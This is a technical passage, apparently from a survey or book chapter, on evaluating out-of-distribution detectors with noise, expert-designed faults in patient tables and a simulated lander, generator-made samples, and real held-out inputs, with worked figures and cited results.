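Every metric in the previous section requires OOD inputs, and the easiest way to get them is to corrupt ID inputs. A tester takes clean recordings, adds noise or imitates a fault, and checks whether the detector scores the corrupted copies higher than the clean ones. Because the tester introduced the fault, they know which inputs contain it and when it began. They can also weaken the fault until the detector no longer detects it, and simulate failures too dangerous to cause.

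Each perturbed input is an altered copy of a clean one, so any difference between their scores comes from the perturbation. Real out-of-distribution groups rarely allow such a controlled comparison. For example, a detector that flags newborns may be reacting to their weight, heart rate or the equipment on their ward.

The right answer to the model's original task also often stays the same. For example, converting a patient's weight from kilograms to pounds doesn't change whether she died in hospital. The tester can run the mortality model on the original and altered records, count the predictions that got worse, and see how many of those the detector flagged. This directly counts the faults operators care about most, which are those that spoil a prediction without raising an alarm. The same count is impossible for a new class, which has no right answer, or when the tester adds so much noise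 that nobody could recognize the original object.

### Plain noise

Early tests often used images of pure noise. Hendrycks and colleagues included three kinds in the test sets for their 2018 work on Outlier Exposure. Gaussian noise draws each pixel value from a bell curve. Rademacher noise sets each value to one of two extremes with equal probability. Blobs are soft-edged patches of colour. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) make blobs by blurring random pixels set to the two extremes, then turning everything below a brightness of 0.75 black.

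Outlier Exposure is a training method that fine-tunes a classifier on a large collection of unrelated images so that its class probabilities on them are nearly equal. The figures below are for a CIFAR-10 classifier before and after this training, with maximum softmax probability as the score. False alarm rates are at 95% detection.

| OOD images | AUROC before | False alarms before | AUROC after | False alarms after |
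|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 94.7% | 14.4% | 99.6% | 0.7% |
| Rademacher noise | 79.9% | 47.6% | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Blobs | 94.5% | 16.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| Textures | 88.4% | 42.8% | 97.7% | 12.2% |
| House numbers | 91.8% | 28.8% | 98.4% | 4.8% |

After the training, the detector nearly solved all three noise tests, but it still raised false alarms on one ID image in eight when tested against photographs of textures. Noise tests are too easy to show which good detectors are better, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in a photograph but are unrelated in Gaussian or Rademacher noise, so almost any measure of image structure separates the two.

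Including noise among the test sets can also inflate a detector's average score. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a density model trained on CIFAR-10 against eight OOD sets and reported a mean AUROC of 65.8%. Without the three noise sets, the mean is 57.8%, not much better than guessing.

Skill at detecting noise also does not necessarily transfer to other OOD inputs. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy images as the training outliers, the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and was no better at detecting other OOD inputs. In another of their experiments, giving difficult outliers more weight in training improved detection of the hardest OOD inputs but made detection of noise slightly worse.

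That last result is a reason to keep noise in a test suite, since a detector that handles hard cases may still miss easy ones. In a more extreme example, the density model separated Gaussian noise from photographs perfectly, but its AUROC on Rademacher noise was 44%, worse than guessing. Noise tests work as a minimum requirement, and their results should be left out of the average.

### Noise drawn in feature space

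A tester can also draw random values for a network's features instead of computing them from an image. Singh, Singh and Dhelim (2026) did this in *Multi-objective Big Bang Big Crunch framework*, which describes a classifier for rice diseases and varieties. They wanted to test it on new farms, seasons and cameras, but their public data set has no clean labels for site or season.

Singh and colleagues used a pretrained network to turn each photograph into 1,280 features. They computed the mean μ and variance σ² of each feature over the training set, then drew as many OOD vectors from the Gaussian distribution N(μ, diag(σ²)) as there were test photographs. They ran the classifier 20 times on each vector, with random parts of the classifier switched off. They used two measures of uncertainty as OOD scores and reported AUROCs of 0.887 for the entropy of the average prediction and 0.886 for BALD,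 which captures disagreement between the runs.

These noise vectors may not be OOD at all, since they match the training data in the mean and variance of every feature. They differ mainly in having no correlations between features. The squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean can quantify this difference. With d features, it averages d for the training data and the trace of R⁻¹ for the noise vectors, where R is the correlation matrix of the training features. The eigenvalues of R average one, so this trace is at least d, and it equals d only if the features are uncorrelated. With two features and a correlation of 0.9, the average is 2 for the training data and 10.5 for the noise. If the features were Gaussian and uncorrelated, the noise vectors would follow the same distribution as the training data, and any detector would have an expected AUROC of 0.5.

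Features in real networks are usually correlated, so most of these vectors probably don't resemble the features of any photograph. Gaussian draws can also be negative, which features cannot be in the standard design of MobileNetV2, the network used here. The vectors are therefore OOD, but they test the classifier on values that the earlier part of the system would never produce, even with a camera fault or a new farm.

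Singh and colleagues call their test a "lower-bound scenario" and acknowledge that it does not capture the full complexity of real agricultural shifts. Passing it can serve as a minimum requirement for a detector, but does not guarantee a minimum level of performance in the field, because photographs from a new farm may keep most of the correlations and be harder to detect.

### Designing faults for a patient table

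People who know the equipment, such as nurses, technicians and engineers, can help design more useful perturbations. They list the faults they have seen or worry about. The tester writes each fault as a formula with a parameter for severity, then chooses severities from barely noticeable to obvious. The experts look at examples and reject any that are normal or that the real system could never produce. The tester reports results separately for each fault.

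Suppose a mortality model reads a table of hourly measurements, with temperature in degrees Celsius, weight in kilograms, glucose in mmol/L and blood pressure in mmHg. A first list of faults might look like this:

| Fault | Change to the record | Severity | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer set to Fahrenheit | T becomes 1.8T + 32 | share of readings affected | 37 becomes 98.6, impossible in Celsius |
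| Weight entered in pounds | w becomes 2.2w | on or off | 50 becomes 110, quite ordinary |
| Glucose sent in mg/dL | g becomes 18g | share of readings affected | 5.5 becomes 99, hardly ever real |
| Pressure sensor mounted too low | add 0.74 mmHg per centimetre to both pressures | 5 to 40 cm | 3.7 to 30 mmHg too high, plausible |
| Systolic and diastolic pressure swapped | exchange the two columns | share of readings affected | two plausible values, impossible pair |
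| Oxygen sensor frozen | repeat the last reading | 10 minutes to 24 hours | plausible at first, then too steady |

The three unit errors need very different detectors. If temperatures in the training data have a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, a reading of 98.6 is 88 standard deviations above a mean of 37. A simple range check catches it, and hospitals should have one anyway. If the system already rejects such values, testing the OOD detector on them only inflates its score.

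Weights entered in pounds instead of kilograms are harder to test with because the error doesn't always produce an unusual value. If the mean is 80 kg and the standard deviation is 20, an average patient's weight becomes 176, which is 4.8 standard deviations above the mean. The weight of a 50 kg patient becomes 110, only 1.5 standard deviations above it. Unless her height or another column reveals the error, her record looks like that of a heavier patient, and no detector can be expected to flag it. An incorrect record is not necessarily OOD, so the report should count records like hers separately. Otherwise, a good detector will seem to fail on them.

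Swapped systolic and diastolic blood pressures show why a detector has to consider combinations of values. For example, a patient's pressure of 95/75 might be recorded as 75/95. If systolic pressure has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20, and diastolic pressure a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 12, both recorded values are within 2.3 standard deviations of their means, so they pass a range check. But the two pressures normally rise and fall together. If their correlation is 0.7, the pair has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 31, compared with an average of 2 for ordinary records.

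The sensor mounted too low is the best kind of perturbation on this list because its severity has a physical unit. A test can show that the detector flags a 25 cm error but misses a 10 cm one, and a technician can judge whether 10 cm matters. If severity were on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 1, nobody could judge that without looking up the formula.

Testers also have to change everything that the fault would change. If the table contains a body mass index, the weight error must change it too, because the software would calculate the index from the wrong weight. Otherwise the detector may flag a mismatch between the two columns that a real entry error would never produce. This generation artefact makes the fault look easier to detect than it is. The best way to avoid this is to apply the fault as early as possible, in the raw signal, and let the ordinary software process it.

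### Multiplying one column of a medical table

Ulmer and colleagues' intensive-care test multiplied a single column by up to 10,000, which is the simplest version of a unit error. Most of the networks became more confident as the factor grew, likely because of how their units work. Most neural networks consist of rectified linear units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. As the factor c grows, each unit eventually stays either off or on, and from then on the logit for death is linear in c, with the form A + Bc.

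Suppose that line is −1 + 0.05c. The predicted probability of death is then 38% at c = 10, 98% at c = 100 and almost 100% at c = 1,000. If the slope B were negative, the probability would approach zero and the network would be just as confident in the opposite answer. The network would stay uncertain only if B were exactly zero. The squared Mahalanobis distance computed on the table itself eventually grows in proportion to c², so a distance score can easily detect a perturbation that a confidence score misses.

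The test exposes this failure well because it covers a wide range of factors and the trend is clear. It imitates hospital errors less well. Confusing pounds with kilograms changes a value by a factor of 2.2, misplacing a decimal point by one place changes it by 10, and confusing grams with milligrams changes it by 1,000, but few mistakes produce a factor of 10,000. Multiplication also leaves zeros unchanged, so a column that is mostly zeros hardly changes at any factor. Averaging over randomly chosen columns therefore mixes absurd values with records that are still normal.

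The effect of multiplying a feature also depends on whether the tester does it before or after standardization, in which many pipelines subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Multiplying before standardization imitates a unit error, while multiplying afterward scales the patient's distance from the mean and leaves an average patient unchanged. Two studies could therefore both report scaling a feature by ten but give their detectors very different inputs.

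### Seventeen unit tests for image detectors

Software engineers use unit tests to check that a small piece of a program does something simple correctly. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply the idea to detectors for ImageNet classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They published 17 sets of synthetic images along with NINCO, their collection of natural OOD photographs:

- uniform noise, Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled
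- black, white, a random shade of grey, and a single random colour
- three stripes of random colours, three stripes of primary colours (each channel fully on or off), and 4 to 20 horizontal or vertical stripes
- three kinds of smooth noise, blurred shuffled photographs, and blobs

Each set has 400 images with the same sizes and file formats as random ImageNet photographs. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the 400 images, although testers can choose a different limit. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failed tests, which should be zero for a strong detector, and leaving these images out of any average. Accepting every black image is a serious fault, but it would lower a detector's mean score over many sets by only a few points.

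Three detectors that were often among the best on natural photographs did surprisingly poorly on these tests. ViM, which combines a network's features with its logits, and the Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 classifiers. Two scores based on the angle between an image's features and each class failed several tests on only 7 classifiers apiece. The table gives the share of images accepted in six of the tests for a Vision Transformer and two versions of ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. "Pretrained" means that the network first learned from a larger set of about 21,000 classes.

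| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Grey | One random colour | Horizontal stripes | Rademacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Transformer, pretrained | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Maximum softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 42.5% |
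| ConvNeXt, not pretrained | Maximum softmax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |

The Mahalanobis score is perfect on one classifier and useless on another, so a test result applies only to the combination of classifier and score tested. The pretrained ConvNeXt also shows why results should be reported separately even for tests that look redundant. With the Mahalanobis score, it rejects nearly all images of a single random colour but accepts every black image. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that a broken or covered camera could easily produce black, white or grey images, so these failures matter in practice.

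A set of 400 images does not always provide 400 independent tests. The black images differ only in their dimensions, and each detector in the table accepts either all of them or none. Sets with random content can measure the acceptance rate more finely. With 400 independent images and a true acceptance rate of 10%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

These results are from 2023 and cover the classifiers of that time. The tests take little effort to run on a new model, so there is little reason to skip them.

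### Nine faults in a simulated lander

Images are easy to perturb because they are fixed, but a system that acts on the world is harder to perturb because a fault changes its next action and therefore its next observation. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) tests detectors on such systems. Its example is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that a trained program lands by choosing between firing one of three engines and doing nothing. Eight numbers describe the spacecraft's state: its position, speed, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground.

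They fitted eight detectors on 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps. For each of nine faults they then recorded 20 flights in which the fault begins at step 166. The severity σ runs from 0 to 1. They edited the recordings afterwards for the five faults in the sensor data, but applied the four faults in the engines or the physics during flight, so that the program had to react to them. The best detector for each fault, by AUROC, got these results:

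| Fault | Change at severity σ | Best AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | noise of σ standard deviations on each reading | 0.999 | 0% |
| Broken correlation | shuffle some readings over time | 0.999 | 0% |
| Sensor dropout | set each reading to zero with probability 0.8σ | 0.998 | 0% |
| Regime switch | shift readings by 2σ standard deviations and spread them out | 0.997 | 0.6% |
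| Scaled dynamics | multiply each change in state by 1 + 1.5σ | 0.927 | 17% |
| Stuck engine control | repeat an old command | 0.919 | 51% |
| Gradual drift | reach the scaled dynamics over 200 steps | 0.869 | 49% |
| Delayed readings | show the state from up to 10 steps earlier | 0.697 | 85% |
| Scaled dynamics, main engine only | multiply changes only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% |

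Other detectors performed close to chance on the last two faults. A detector that summarizes recent readings by statistics such as means and slopes was the best on the first three faults but had an AUROC of only 0.533 on delayed readings. The detector with the best average, 0.874, uses a group of networks to predict the next state from the current state and command, and takes the smallest prediction error as its score. Delayed readings all come from normal flight, so only a detector that compares them with the commands or with each other over time could detect the delay.

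The near-perfect scores for sensor noise may be partly due to the ground-contact readings. Mittag and colleagues add noise to all eight numbers, including the two that record ground contact. In clean data these two are always 0 or 1, so a reading of 0.3 is easy to spot. Something similar may help detectors with the scaled dynamics, which are meant to imitate a change in mass, friction or engine strength. If the simulator scales changes in position along with changes in speed, the lander travels further than its recorded speed allows, which a heavier payload would not cause.

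### Comparing scores at the same moment of a flight

The AUROCs in the table depend on a careful choice of negatives. A lander behaves differently near the ground than high above it, so a detector's score may rise during a normal flight. This rise can inflate the AUROC under the obvious method, which labels the steps before the fault as normal and those after it as abnormal, then compares their scores within each flight. Mittag and colleagues checked this by pretending that a fault began at step 166 of clean flights. One detector, which measures how quickly similar flights diverge, separated the steps before and after that point with an AUROC of 0.812, although no fault had occurred.

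They therefore compare each score after the fault with the score at the same time step of a clean flight that began from the same random starting conditions. Under this matched-time comparison, the divergence detector's average AUROC falls from 0.901 to 0.539, while the prediction-error detector's falls only from 0.935 to 0.874. Without it, the two detectors would have looked almost equally good. The same problem arises when testing a detector on recordings of anything that normally changes over time, such as an operation or a patient's recovery.

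For the five faults edited into recordings, the faulty and clean flights are identical except for the fault. For the other four, the program reacts to the fault and the flights diverge, so the comparison also includes the fault's consequences. A detector of unusual states performed best on the stuck engine control, even though it had no information about the engine, because a lander with a stuck engine soon ends up in unusual states.

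How well a detector works depends on the severity of a fault as well as its type. Mittag and colleagues repeated the scaled-dynamics test of the prediction-error detector at several severities. Its AUROC was 0.608 at a severity of 0.1, 0.826 at 0.4 and 0.927 at 0.8, and its false alarm rate fell from 70% to 17%. The table above gives only the result for 0.8, where every change in state is 2.2 times its normal size. It doesn't show that the detector can barely detect a 15% change.

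A detector with a high AUROC could still be slow to raise an alarm. The prediction-error detector raises one only when a score exceeds the highest value seen in clean validation data. With this strict threshold, it took an average of 272 steps to react, out of a possible 334, and it never reacted to the fault limited to the main engine. The detector based on recent statistics took 49 steps. A fast alarm is weak evidence that a detector works, since a detector with frequent false alarms will also raise one soon after a fault. The fastest detector for the main-engine fault had an AUROC of 0.470, slightly worse than chance.

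All these figures come from one simulated task and one trained program. Mittag and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the benchmark, and the detectors may well rank differently on another task. The experiment does show that expectations about detectors can be unreliable. Mittag and colleagues had expected a method designed to accumulate small deviations to be good at detecting gradual drift, but it was not the best. Mahalanobis distance also did worse than expected on displaced readings.

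### Faults that nobody listed

Critics of expert-designed perturbations object that experts can only test the faults they can imagine. A hospital's list will include a disconnected sensor, which everybody has seen, but may omit a software update that silently changes how a monitor rounds its readings. People are also most likely to have already protected against the faults they have thought of, so a detector may perform worse on other faults than the test results suggest.

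The objection is right that passing the unit tests does not certify a detector, as Bitterwolf and colleagues' results illustrate. On their pretrained Vision Transformer, the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores both passed all 17 tests. On natural OOD photographs, however, the Mahalanobis score accepted 28% on average and the nearest-neighbour score 63%. An engineer who relied on the unit tests alone would not have seen this difference and could have deployed the worse detector.

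A detector's failure on a perturbation is informative even if the list of perturbations is incomplete. A detector that accepts every black image will miss a covered camera, however well it does on other inputs. The engineer learns exactly what is wrong and can fix it before deployment. Perturbations can therefore rule out detectors, even though they cannot certify those that pass. The perturbations must be realistic, because a failure on an input that can never occur is harmless.

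Asking several experts separately to list possible faults helps show how many the combined list leaves out. If one expert names 12 faults, another names 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate for the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they named 16, so about four are missing. The estimate assumes that the experts think independently, which colleagues rarely do, and shared blind spots make the true total higher than the estimate.

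Anyone who can describe a fault precisely enough to simulate it can often write a rule to catch it. For example, two lines of code will reject black images. Adding the rule is sensible, but passing the black-image test is then no evidence that the detector can handle other surprises. The same problem arises when engineers use simulated faults to set a detector's threshold and then report its performance on those faults. For a test suite to remain useful as evidence, engineers need to keep some of its faults, preferably whole types, out of the design process. A detector tuned on sensor noise at one severity will probably do well on sensor noise at another, but that is little evidence that it can detect a delayed reading.

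## Testing with samples from generative models

Generative models can supply abnormal inputs that nobody thought to list. Advocates of this approach argue that hand-made perturbations are often unlike anything that occurs in use, while a good generator can produce inputs that are both plausible and varied. It can also produce near-OOD inputs on demand.

*Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) adds unexpected objects, such as sheep and dumped furniture, to driving scenes. It uses inpainting, in which a generative model redraws part of a photograph from a text description. The rest of the scene stays almost the same, and the new object's lighting tends to match it, even at night. Objects pasted in from other photographs, by contrast, often have the wrong size or lighting. Real photographs of strange objects on roads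 mostly come from the web and differ from the training images in other ways too.

### Searching a generator for a detector's worst mistakes

Even a large set of real OOD images has gaps. For instance, a collection of cat photographs won't include every combination of eye and fur colour. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) propose a method called Evaluation-via-Generation, which searches those gaps for the images that a detector most confidently classifies as in-distribution.

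The method starts with a generator g, which turns a short list of numbers z into an image g(z). There are three kinds of generator. The first takes five numbers and uses them to rotate, shift, scale and shear a real OOD image. The second takes four numbers and uses them to change the colours of a real OOD image. The third, StyleGAN2, takes 64 numbers. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. One GAN was trained on house numbers and another on celebrity faces, both of which are OOD for a detector trained on CIFAR-10.

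Next, they searched for the z with the lowest OOD score, s(g(z)). A search that accepts only lower scores tends to get stuck in local minima, so they used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each z with probability proportional to exp(−s(g(z))/T). At each step, the walk proposes a small random change to z. It accepts the change if the score falls, and accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T) if the score rises by Δ. They scaled the scores to have a standard deviation of one on ID images and set T to 1, so the walk accepts a rise of one standard deviation 37% of the time and can escape shallow local minima. They ran 5,000 walks of 2,000 steps and kept the lowest-scoring image from each.

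The search uses only the detector's scores, but it requires ten million of them. At the measured speeds, computing them takes about half an hour for maximum softmax probability and three days for CSI, a detector that learns its features without class labels.

The table shows results for four detectors on house numbers. MinRank is the rank of the lowest-scoring OOD image among 10,000 ID test images. The last two columns give it as the share of ID images the detector would have to flag to catch every OOD image.

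| Detector | AUROC, real images | AUROC, worst GAN images | ID images flagged to catch all real ones | ID images flagged to catch all GAN ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.893 | 18% | 31% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.620 | 44% | 82% |
| SNGP | 0.994 | 0.488 | 76% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.169 | 99% | 100% |

The four detectors score almost the same on real house numbers, but their scores differ widely after the search. None of the detectors tested was robust throughout. CSI's AUROC on faces, for example, fell from 0.890 to 0.484. The search also found specific weaknesses that an engineer could try to fix. The Mahalanobis detector confidently accepted pink and cyan images, and another detector kept accepting photographs of blond women.

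Some of the drop comes from the number of images tried. A MinRank run covers up to two million generated images, and the worst of two million will usually score lower than the worst of a few thousand, even if the generator reproduces real house numbers perfectly. Scoring random samples from the same GAN as well would help separate the effect of the generator from the effect of the search.

The images are not always plausible either. Yoon and colleagues found that the search sometimes reached values of z for which the GAN produced noise-like images, which did not happen when they sampled from it normally. They kept these images because they were clearly not ID. That is a fair reason to count them as failures, but the method was supposed to avoid unrealistic inputs.

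The GANs were trained on 65,930 real images of house numbers and 162,770 of faces, which is a more serious limitation for anyone short of abnormal data. An engineer with that many recordings of a fault would have little need to generate more. Text-to-image models already trained on broad collections avoid this problem, at least for subjects they can depict.

### Worst-case and average-case results

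AUROC measures how well a detector ranks a random OOD input, while the search looks for the worst one. If one generated image in 100,000 fools a detector completely, the detector's AUROC falls by only 0.00001. A random test of 5,000 images has about a 5% chance of including such an image, but a search might find one in minutes.

How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from. If a system receives ten images of this kind a year by chance, the detector will miss one about every 10,000 years. But someone who wants to get an image past the detector can run the same search and submit the result right away. Worst-case results are therefore the right measure for a content filter that people try to evade. For a ventilator whose sensors fail at random, the average over plausible faults matters more, and a search is mainly useful for finding weaknesses to fix.

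The AUROCs for searched images measure performance on images chosen to make the detector fail, so Outlier Exposure's 0.620 does not mean that it would rank 62% of pairs correctly if new house numbers were drawn at random. A good worst-case result is also hard to interpret, because the search may have been too short to find a failure, or the generator may be unable to produce the images that would cause one.

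### Abnormal text from a language model

For text, the generator can be a large language model. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B write OOD text for a classifier of toxic online comments. For near OOD text, the prompt included real ID comments as examples. For far OOD text, such as maths problems, the model first wrote a few examples and then used them to guide the rest, which made the output more varied. A filter removed texts that were invalid, repetitive, very long or very short.

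They used the results to train a detector, not to test one. The detector was a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that classified text as toxic, non-toxic or OOD. For comparison, they trained the same model on real OOD text from the collections used in the test. The table gives the miss rate at 95% acceptance.

| OOD test texts | Trained on generated text | Trained on real OOD text |
|---|---|---|
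| Maths problems | 0% | 0% |
| Programming problems | 0% | 0% |
| Film reviews | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| ToxiGen | 12.7% | 4.8% |

Training on the generated text helped, since maximum softmax probability, which uses no OOD training, missed 92% of the film reviews. But generated text worked less well than real text for near-OOD inputs, which suggests that the language model did not cover the full range of real near-OOD text.

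Using generated text for testing requires more care than using it for training. A detector can still learn a good boundary from a training set with many odd or mislabelled examples, but every bad example in a test set directly changes the result. The tester therefore has to check that each text is OOD, and a filter for length and repetition does not check this. The tester should also avoid text from the same model and prompts that produced the detector's training data, because the detector may have learned only to recognize Llama's style.

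Style can affect results even on established test sets. For example, a language model generated the toxic and harmless statements about minority groups in ToxiGen. A detector might separate these statements from the human-written ID comments partly by recognizing machine-written text. Abbas and colleagues' detector cannot rely only on style, though, because it also caught most of the film reviews and all of the maths problems, which people wrote.

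### Images steered by a detector's score

*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Jiang et al., 2025) describes SynOOD, a method that edits ID photographs until they are only just OOD. First, a model that can describe images lists what surrounds the main subject, which for a panda might be bamboo, leaves and a railing. A diffusion model, which creates images by removing noise step by step, then redraws the photograph using this list as its text prompt. SynOOD computes the new image's energy score with an ImageNet classifier and uses the gradient of that score to adjust the diffusion model's starting noise. It repeats this three times. As the loss is written, each adjustment lowers the energy, so the image looks more normal to the classifier while the prompt moves its content away from pandas.

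These images were also intended for training. Li and colleagues used them to fine-tune a detector based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and its average AUROC over four OOD sets rose from 94.2% to 97.0%. Images generated without steering raised it only to 95.0%. On a separate benchmark, AUROC rose by about two points for both near OOD images (75.5% to 77.6%) and far ones (94.3% to 96.2%). The near-boundary images did not help much more with near OOD inputs than with far ones, perhaps because an image near one classifier's boundary has little in common with the near OOD images that a camera would record.

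SynOOD images would be an unfair test set for a detector that uses that classifier's energy score, because the same score steered their generation. Another detector could beat it just by making different mistakes. Yoon and colleagues showed how large this effect can be by testing each detector on the worst-case images found for the others. Outlier Exposure and CSI detected each other's worst cases, so each would look excellent on images tuned against the other.

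Steering the generator with a detector outside the comparison only partly solves the problem, because similar detectors often fail on the same images. In the same experiment, images that fooled one classifier trained on auxiliary outliers often fooled others of the same design. It is fairer to run a separate search against each detector, with the same generator and number of steps, or to generate the images without using any detector's score. The same problem arises with *GOOD* (2025), which guides a diffusion model with the ID classifier, and *BOOD* (2025), which generates images from features near a classifier's decision boundary.

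### Detectors that flag the generator

A detector may flag a generated image because of traces left by the generator, regardless of what the image shows. Current generators leave such traces even in images that people find photorealistic. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, had a model write a caption for each, and gave the captions to four recent image generators. A classifier trained to separate the photographs from the generated images did so almost perfectly for all four generators, although both sets showed much the same things.

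These traces remain even after the images are shrunk heavily. For *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) generated images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with three of those generators and reduced them from 512 × 512 pixels to 32 × 32. All 17 classifiers they trained distinguished these images from real ones with 97% to 99.9% accuracy. On images from a generator that was not used in training, accuracy fell to between 79% and 96%.

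AUROC stayed between 0.98 and 0.999 despite that drop, so the drop doesn't show that artefacts matter less with a new generator. The classifier with the lowest accuracy caught only 58% of the new generator's images at its usual threshold, but its AUROC was 0.999 because it still ranked nearly all the generated images above the real ones. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Five detectors missed roughly 4,300 to 5,800 of 10,000 images from an unfamiliar generator, while the best had an AUROC of 0.966. AUROC is therefore the metric that artefacts can inflate most easily.

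These classifiers were trained to detect generated images, though, and OOD detectors normally are not. A network does not necessarily use every trace that it could. Odunlami and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier that had an error rate of 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. But when they trained 90 networks normally, on generated images alone, the networks that made fewer errors on generated images also tended to make fewer on real ones.

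Artefacts can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion model used as a density model failed badly at detecting photographs of textures, and attributes such failures to a focus on low-level relations between pixels. Khan and colleagues describe their generated images as smoother than real ones, and density models often give smooth images high likelihood. A density model might therefore accept a generated OOD image even though it would flag a real photograph of the same thing.

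### Putting normal inputs through the same generator

Testers can measure this effect by putting normal inputs through the same process and checking whether the detector flags them. For example, if they make OOD images by replacing a car with a generated sheep, they can replace the car with a generated car as a control. De Jorge and colleagues included this control in their street scenes, adding generated cars and people as well as unexpected objects, so that a model could not succeed just by separating synthetic objects from real ones.

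Suppose that a detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, and that their means are 0 for real ID images, 1 for regenerated ID images and 2 for generated OOD images. The three possible comparisons give:

| Comparison | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Generated OOD against real ID | 0.92 |
| Regenerated ID against real ID | 0.76 |
| Generated OOD against regenerated ID | 0.76 |

Reporting only the first row would make this detector look much better than it is. The second row should be close to 0.5, but it isn't, because the detector responds strongly to the generator. The third row is a better estimate than the first of how well the detector picks up the abnormality itself. At the threshold that accepts 95% of real ID images, the detector would flag 64% of the OOD images but also 26% of the regenerated normal ones.

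The effect may be small. *Reference-Guided Diffusion Inpainting For Multimodal Counterfactual Generation* (2025) replaced 372 objects in driving scenes with regenerated versions of themselves, and an object detector's confidence in those it found fell only modestly. The paper tested one generator and one object detector, so a tester should still run the control on each new combination.

The control has to match the OOD images in everything except content, including the size of the edited region, the strength of the edit and the file format. *SFLD* (2025) gets close to this with pairs of real and generated images that look almost identical. It also helps to test edits that add no object. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) pasted patches of road texture onto the road to see how the sharp edges alone affected object detectors.

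Even a careful control can miss some artefacts, because a generator may be worse at producing images of unusual things. It was probably trained on millions of images of cars but few of cracked turbine blades, so the generated blades may carry stronger traces than the regenerated cars. *BOOD* acknowledges that its results may be worse on data very different from its diffusion model's training data. If the tester has even a few real OOD images, regenerating those too would show how much the process changes the score of an image that was already abnormal.

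### Generated samples that are really normal

A generator can also fail to produce anything abnormal, either by not following the prompt or by leaving enough of the original subject that the image is still ID. One SynOOD example shows the separated components of a cheeseburger. Cheeseburger is an ImageNet class, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a bun, a patty and some lettuce on a table still belong to it.

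If a share m of the supposed OOD inputs are ordinary ID inputs, a detector with a true AUROC of A will have a measured AUROC of about (1 − m)A + m/2. With 10% mislabelled, 0.98 becomes 0.93. The error is much larger in a worst-case search, because the search looks for the inputs that seem most normal and will find the mislabelled ones first. Yoon and colleagues were fairly safe from this problem because a GAN trained on house numbers is unlikely to generate an ID image such as a horse, but a general text-to-image model could easily do so.

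The same mistake can make the controls unreliable. When Khan and colleagues asked for bullfrogs, one generator occasionally drew bulls. CIFAR-10 has a class for frogs but none for cattle, so a detector would be right to flag the bulls, but a tester using them as regenerated ID images would count those flags as errors. Khan and colleagues fixed the problem by adding scientific names to the prompts.

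Automatic filters catch some of these failures. De Jorge and colleagues run a separate model on the edited region and reject the image if that model can't find the requested object. This is efficient, but it may also remove objects that are hard to recognize, which would make the test easier. The detector under test should never be used as the filter, because discarding the images it scores as normal would remove its misses from the evaluation.

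People are better judges of borderline cases. For *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), human curators removed partial objects and images with badly mismatched colours. The best way to check the labels would be to have reviewers sort a mix of generated and real ID samples without knowing which are which. If they look at 300 random samples labelled OOD and find none that are actually ID, the mislabelled share is probably below 1% (with 95% confidence). That is accurate enough for computing AUROC, but in a worst-case search someone should check every image that the result depends on.

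Reviewers also need to know what the detector is for. Abbas and colleagues looked at 145 ToxiGen statements that their detector had failed to mark as OOD and found that it had correctly labelled 111 of them as toxic or non-toxic. If the detector is meant just to prevent wrong decisions about toxicity, only the other 34 count as misses.

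## Testing with real inputs held out or excluded from training

Some researchers prefer to test with real abnormal inputs rather than make them. They argue that many datasets already contain such inputs, which testers can find by looking at what the model's designers left out. For example, a hospital that builds a model for adults also has records of children, and a factory that trains a model on one machine has recordings from the others. Testers don't have to simulate these inputs or check them for traces left by a generator.

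Real abnormal inputs also differ from normal ones in ways that are hard to specify. When a patient develops a severe infection, her heart rate may rise while her blood pressure and urine output fall. Her doctors then order more blood tests and start drugs that change the same readings again. Each value may be unremarkable by itself. Multiplying one column by ten reproduces none of these correlations, and a tester who tries to specify them all will probably get some wrong.

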